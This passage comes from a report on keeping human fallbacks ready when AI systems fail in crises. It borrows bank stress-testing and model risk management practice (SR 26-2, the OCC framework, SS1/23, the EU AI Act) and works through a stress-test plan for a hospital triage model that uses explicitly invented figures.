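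Muting sepsis alerts can also make results worse, while Petrov's response to the Soviet false alarm shows that people can correct a machine's error.

Drivers who trust automation too much may never take over. *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), from the NTSB, the US transport accident investigator, examines two crashes in 2024 that killed three people. In both, a Ford in hands-free mode hit stationary vehicles at over 70 mph, and neither the driver nor the car braked. The driver in San Antonio kept looking at the car's screen, and brief glances at the road were enough to reset the distraction alarm. In each case, the driver just ahead had swerved around the obstacle, although one then hit a barrier. The Ford driver in the second crash was also impaired and speeding, so trust in the automation was not the only cause.

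Evidence on loss of practice is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study of 19 experienced doctors in Poland who examined patients' bowels for growths that can become cancer. In examinations without AI, they found such growths in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI and in 22.4% afterwards. The study compared only the three months before the introduction with the three months after, so a change in the patients might explain some of the drop.

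In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors in Norway before, during and after they used AI. Experienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of patients before using AI and 27.2% after it was removed. The difference was not statistically significant, but the results are also consistent with a true fall of about five percentage points. Neither study tested doctors in an emergency, where lost practice might matter more.

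### A checklist for the fallback

| Requirement | What to check before relying on it |
|---|---|
| Capacity at peak demand | Multiply the most cases expected in a crisis by the share the system might refer and the minutes each takes. Compare the result with the staff who could get to work that day. |
| Independence from the failed system | List the sensors, power, networks, data and suppliers that both depend on, then disconnect each in a drill. |
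| Regular practice | Have staff do the task without AI, including in unannounced drills with missing or wrong readings. Record their errors and how long they take to understand the problem. |
| A stated trigger | Write down the thresholds for switching over, who makes the decision, and what evidence is needed to switch back. |

Copies of one component can all fail from the same cause. According to Occupational Health & Safety's *AF 447 Final Report Highlights Pilots' Training* (2012), ice probably blocked all three of flight 447's airspeed probes. At least one trigger should also work without outcome data, which may arrive after the crisis has ended. One such trigger is a queue longer than the staff can clear in an hour.

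Practice takes time away from other work, but it also produces useful data. If staff handle a randomly chosen one in twenty ordinary cases without the AI, the operator can compare their current error rate with the system's.

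## Stress testing AI with methods from banking

Whether a fallback is adequate depends on how bad the crisis is. Two extra nurses may be enough for a heatwave but far too few for a pandemic. The same is true of the money banks hold against losses. Bank supervisors therefore set a severe scenario and calculate what each bank would lose in it. If a bank would end up too weak, they make it act in advance.

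### How a bank stress test works

A bank's capital is roughly what it owns minus what it owes, and it absorbs losses before depositors lose anything. Supervisors divide it by the bank's risk-weighted assets, a total in which riskier loans count for more. The test has four steps:

1. The supervisor writes a scenario, such as a deep recession with falling house prices.
2. The bank or the supervisor projects the losses on each portfolio. For loans, loss = amount lent × share that defaults × share of the money lost in a default.
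3. They subtract the losses from capital, add the income the bank would still earn, and compare the lowest capital ratio with a minimum.
4. A bank that falls below the minimum has to rebuild its capital, for example by selling shares or cutting dividends.

Suppose a bank has £14.5 billion of capital and £100 billion of risk-weighted assets, a ratio of 14.5%.

| Portfolio | Size (£bn) | Share that defaults | Share lost in a default | Loss (£bn) |
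|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgages | 80 | 4% | 20% | 0.64 |
| Business loans | 40 | 8% | 45% | 1.44 |
| Credit cards | 10 | 15% | 80% | 1.20 |
| Trading | – | – | – | 1.50 |

The losses total £4.78 billion. If the bank still earns £1.3 billion and its risk-weighted assets stay the same, its capital falls to about £11.0 billion, or 11.0% of those assets. The bank would pass if the minimum were 9%, but would need about £1 billion more capital if it were 12%.

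In the Bank of England's 2025 test, which simulated a deep global recession with rising inflation and interest rates, the combined ratio of the major UK banks also fell from 14.5% to 11.0%. No bank had to strengthen its capital. However, most of the room to spare came from capital the banks held beyond what the rules required, which they are free to reduce.

### Starting from the failure

In a reverse stress test, testers first define a failure, such as a bank running out of capital, and look for the mildest events that would cause it. They then judge how plausible those events are and what would prevent them.

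Suppose a bank has $12 billion of capital and $100 billion of long-term bonds, which lose about 6% of their market value for every percentage point that bond yields rise. A two-point rise would wipe out the bank's capital at market prices. The bank should prepare for such a rise even if nobody predicts one.

This is useful for AI because many different crises damage a system in the same few ways. A power cut, a cyberattack and a flood can all stop blood-test results from reaching a hospital model. Testers who start from the loss of those results don't need to have thought of the flood. They still need to know how the system works, and they can miss a failure that nobody understands yet.

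### The record in 2008 and 2023

A bank can check its daily value at risk, the cut-off where the worst losses begin, by counting the days when its losses exceed it. If the 99% figure is right, this should happen on two or three days in 250 trading days. International bank rules tolerate up to four such days a year and treat ten or more as a sign that the model is wrong. If each day were independent, a correct model would reach ten about once in 4,000 years.

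Banks' risk models failed badly in 2007. That August, the finance chief of Goldman Sachs said the bank had seen price moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If prices followed the normal distribution, even one such move would be unlikely in the lifetime of the universe, so the model was wrong. UBS lost $18.7 billion on investments linked to American mortgages in 2007. The bank later told shareholders that its risk measures had relied on the investments' AAA credit ratings and on five years of data from mostly good times. These statistical methods were much simpler than machine learning, but they were also unreliable in conditions missing from their data. Expert opinion offered little protection, because the specialist agencies that issued the AAA ratings had also been too optimistic.

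Stress tests were supposed to correct this, but they depend on someone choosing the right scenario. Between March 2022 and February 2023, the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, raised its interest rate from near zero to over 4.5%. By the end of 2022, Silicon Valley Bank had unrealised losses of about $15 billion on bonds it planned to hold until they matured, almost as much as its shareholders' stake. On 9 March 2023, depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank the next day. Signature Bank and First Republic failed within two months.

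The Federal Reserve's severe scenarios for 2022 and 2023 both assumed a recession with short-term rates near zero. Low rates raise the value of bonds, so Silicon Valley Bank would have looked safer in that scenario than it was. But none of the three banks had taken the test, and Silicon Valley Bank was not due to take it until 2024. The failures therefore show gaps both in the scenarios and in who had to take the test. A reverse test like the one above might have revealed the problem, but the bank's managers would still have had to act on it.

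Stress tests have also had successes. In 2009, at the height of the crisis, the first big US test projected losses of about $600 billion at 19 banks, and regulators required ten of them to raise a total of $75 billion. Over the following years, the largest US banks more than doubled their capital ratios, though new capital rules were part of the reason. The tests also exposed poor data and weak forecasting. In 2014, the Federal Reserve rejected Citigroup's capital plan partly because the bank could not reliably project revenues and losses for important parts of its global business. Even an unfinished stress test of a triage model may likewise help a hospital by revealing that it has no record of the patients the model missed.

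### Managing the risk of each model

Stress tests examine the whole bank. Model risk management deals with the models it uses, where model risk means possible harm from decisions based on wrong or misused outputs. On 17 April 2026, three US regulators issued new guidance on it: the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation. The cover letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), has the number SR 26-2 and replaces the 2011 guidance, SR 11-7. The text itself, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, covers these steps:

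1. **Inventory.** The bank lists the models it uses or is developing, with enough information to understand the risks of each and of all of them together.
2. **Materiality.** It ranks them by exposure, such as the size of the portfolio a model affects, and by purpose. Minor models may need little more than monitoring.
3. **Independent challenge.** Experts who are objective, and who have enough standing to force a change, look for faults throughout the model's life.
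4. **Validation.** Reviewers examine the design and data and compare outputs with real outcomes, normally before first use.
5. **Monitoring.** Staff check whether the model still works as customers, products and markets change.
6. **Adjustments.** If it doesn't, the bank can correct its outputs by hand, recalibrate it or rebuild it.
7. **Limits on use.** The bank restricts a model whose weaknesses it knows about or has not yet had time to examine.

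The banking regulators accept that a bank may urgently need to use a model before validation is complete. In that case, they suggest telling users about its limitations, restricting its use or monitoring it more closely. A hospital that installs a new model in the second week of an epidemic could do the same.

The regulators also ask banks to consider the aggregate risk from models that depend on each other or share assumptions, data or methods. This is the banking version of common-mode failure. An inventory that records each model's data sources makes the problem much easier to find. If a hospital's triage, bed and staffing models all read the same admissions feed, the hospital should stress test them together in a scenario where that feed fails.

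### What the US guidance leaves out

SR 26-2 applies to statistical models and to conventional machine learning, such as a credit score learned from data. It excludes generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which takes actions. The regulators call both "novel and rapidly evolving" and leave banks to choose suitable controls for them. The guidance is also unenforceable, and non-compliance alone will not bring supervisory criticism. Regulators can still act against a bank that breaks the law or manages its models so badly that it becomes unsafe.

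*Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, lists what was dropped from the 2011 guidance. The new text no longer gives detailed advice on comparing value at risk with actual losses, on early-warning measures or on analysing cases where staff overrode a model. It also puts less weight on keeping validators organisationally separate from developers. Banks can continue all of these practices, and some smaller banks had found the old text too rigid. But after the financial crisis that began in 2007, it seems odd to drop detailed advice on comparing predicted with actual losses.

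In April the regulators also said they would issue a request for information on how banks use AI, including generative and agentic systems (OCC, *Model Risk Management*, 2026). In July the Federal Reserve's head of supervision favoured lighter treatment of low-risk AI (Campbell, *Bowman*, 2026). But in September the umbrella group of state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions and risk tiers for examiners to use (Pape, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*, 2026). By October, three national regulators were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems, according to unnamed sources (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say*, 2026).

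On 4 November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework that mainly concerns the systems SR 26-2 excludes. The framework calls them "Super Intelligence", the term a recent presidential order uses for AI. It ranks systems by how much harm a failure could do and how much authority the bank has given them, with less weight on technical sophistication. By that standard, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. SR 26-2 would not count such fixed rules as a model.

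Some of the OCC's suggestions fit crises well. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that monitoring may cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm, and that banks may test how they would suspend a system and continue without it. But the framework creates no new expectations for banks, and the OCC states that it does not imply that banks must add up the risk across systems. That is a serious gap, because many banks may rent the same few general models.

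### Requirements in Britain and the European Union

The UK has firmer expectations for a narrower group of banks. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *SS1/23* (2023) covers banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. It applies to every model that informs a business decision, whatever the technology and whoever built it. Independent validation is one of its five principles. According to Lagan's *Stress-testing models face greater scrutiny under SS1/23*, the regulator extended it to the models used in stress tests in April 2026, closing a gap dating from 2023. The change was sensible because a stress test with a bad loss model gives false reassurance.

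In January 2026, the UK Parliament's Treasury Committee called for AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks set off by automated systems (Reuters' *Britain needs 'AI stress tests' for financial services, lawmakers say* (2026)). The committee had found that regulators ran no such tests of markets or cyber defences (Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026)). In the Bank of England's reply, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*, Breeden (2026) agreed that stress tests are valuable but did not promise a separate one for AI. The Bank is instead analysing AI scenarios to inform its existing tests, working to add them to cyber and operational exercises, and studying correlated trading in simulations.

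The EU's AI Act covers many industries. According to an IBM customer guide, it requires high-risk systems to have risk management throughout their life, human oversight and monitoring after sale, and to meet standards of accuracy and robustness. Its high-risk list includes credit scoring of individuals, triage of emergency patients and safety components in electricity supply, so it applies to two of the crises most important to this report.

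| Rules | Do they cover generative AI? | Legal force | Severe scenario for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | No | Unenforceable guidance | None |
| US, OCC framework | Yes | Guide for examiners | None, but examiners may ask about rare harmful events |
| UK, SS1/23 | Yes, if a bank uses it as a model | Supervisory expectation for some banks | None specific to AI |
| EU, AI Act | Yes, in high-risk uses | Law, with duties phased in | Robustness standards, but no common scenario |

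None of these gives an organisation a ready-made crisis to test its AI against, so it has to write its own.

### A worked plan for a hospital triage model

Suppose an emergency department uses a model to pick out critically ill patients when they arrive. On an ordinary day, 200 people come in and 10 of them are critically ill. The model misses one of the 10 and raises 19 false alarms. If the model is off, nurses assess everyone by hand. The hospital chooses three scenarios and changes the model's inputs to match each one.

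| Scenario | Changes to the inputs | Arrivals per day | Critically ill |
|---|---|---|---|
| New virus, four weeks | Replay records from spring 2020, which the model has never seen, at twice the usual volume | 400 | 40 |
| Heatwave with power cuts, five days | Raise temperatures and heart rates, and delete half the blood tests | 300 | 30 |
| Cyberattack on patient records, ten days | Delete all medical histories, and add delays and typing errors to the rest | 200 | 10 |

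Next, it sets the pass marks, before anyone runs the test. To calculate the crisis loss, doctors decide that a missed patient counts as 50 units and a false alarm as one. There are three marks:

- The model's loss must be no higher than the nurses' loss on the same cases.
- The nurses must have enough hours to take over completely.
- The loss must stay below 500 units a day, whoever does the triage.

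To measure the nurses' errors, the hospital gives them a sample of the same cases, some of them at the end of a night shift. Assessing a patient takes six minutes, or nine without electronic records. The department normally has 36 nurse-hours a day for triage, but in the virus scenario a quarter of the nurses are ill. These are the invented results per day:

| Scenario | Model: missed / false alarms | Model's loss | Nurses: missed / false alarms | Nurses' loss | Nurse-hours needed / available |
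|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New virus | 10 / 72 | 572 | 8 / 90 | 490 | 40 / 27 |
| Heatwave | 3 / 54 | 204 | 6 / 54 | 354 | 30 / 36 |
| Cyberattack | 4 / 19 | 219 | 2 / 38 | 138 | 30 / 36 |

The model passes in the heatwave. In the cyberattack it does worse than the nurses, who have time to take over. In the virus scenario the nurses also do better, but they can see only 270 of the 400 patients. If the model handles the other 130, chosen at random, the loss is about 517 units, above the limit of 500. To get below the limit, the nurses would have to see about 352 patients, which takes roughly eight more hours a day. These extra hours are the hospital's equivalent of a bank's capital shortfall, the amount managers would need to add to pass the test.

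Each result then needs an owner and a consequence.

| Result | Owner | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Heatwave: pass | Head of emergency medicine | The model stays on, and the hospital repeats the test after every update |
| Cyberattack: model worse than nurses | Head of emergency medicine | Nurses take over once the records have been down for 15 minutes |
| New virus: eight hours short | Chief nurse | Staff from other wards train in triage by a fixed date. If they don't, the chief executive must arrange to divert some ambulances in a surge |

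Someone who neither bought nor built the model should choose the scenarios and check the results, because a hospital that designs its own test may choose a crisis that its system can handle.

The hospital can then use a reverse test to look for worse scenarios. Suppose it defines failure as 20 missed patients a day. The number missed is arrivals × share critically ill × miss rate, so failure is impossible on an ordinary day, when only 10 patients are critically ill. With the virus, failure would require a miss rate of 50%, twice the 25% in the test. A cyberattack during an epidemic is an obvious candidate for causing failure, since the cyberattack alone raised the miss rate to 40%. None of the three original scenarios combined the two.

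### What does not carry over

A pound of capital absorbs a pound of loss from any source, whether mortgages or trading, but AI has no such general reserve. At the hospital, extra nurses can't replace a failed network, and a spare generator doesn't help when staff are ill. The hospital can express different harms in one unit, as it does for expected loss, but it can't add its reserves together. It therefore needs a separate pass mark for each reserve, because it can fail if any one runs out.

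A bank can also list its loans, but nobody can list everything staff might ask a general reasoning model to do. A doctor may use one to summarise notes in the morning and, when the wards fill up, to suggest which patients to move. The second use may never have been tested, and people improvise in a crisis. An inventory of general models should therefore list uses, with the data and actions allowed for each. Morrison Foerster describes similar documentation in the OCC framework, including what a system is not meant to do and when a person must step in. A hospital could block unlisted uses, but that would also block some helpful improvisation. As a compromise, it could name a senior doctor who can approve a new use for a few days, with a person checking every answer.

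AI models also need testing more often than banks do. The Bank of England has reduced its main capital test to once every two years, which is reasonable because a book of mortgages changes slowly. A supplier can replace a general model several times in that period, and each version needs its own test. The hospital can automate the replay of old records and run it on every update, but drills with real nurses are expensive and will happen less often. It should also repeat the drill whenever it cuts staff, because managers who cut triage nurses after a good result will have removed the reserve that made the result possible.
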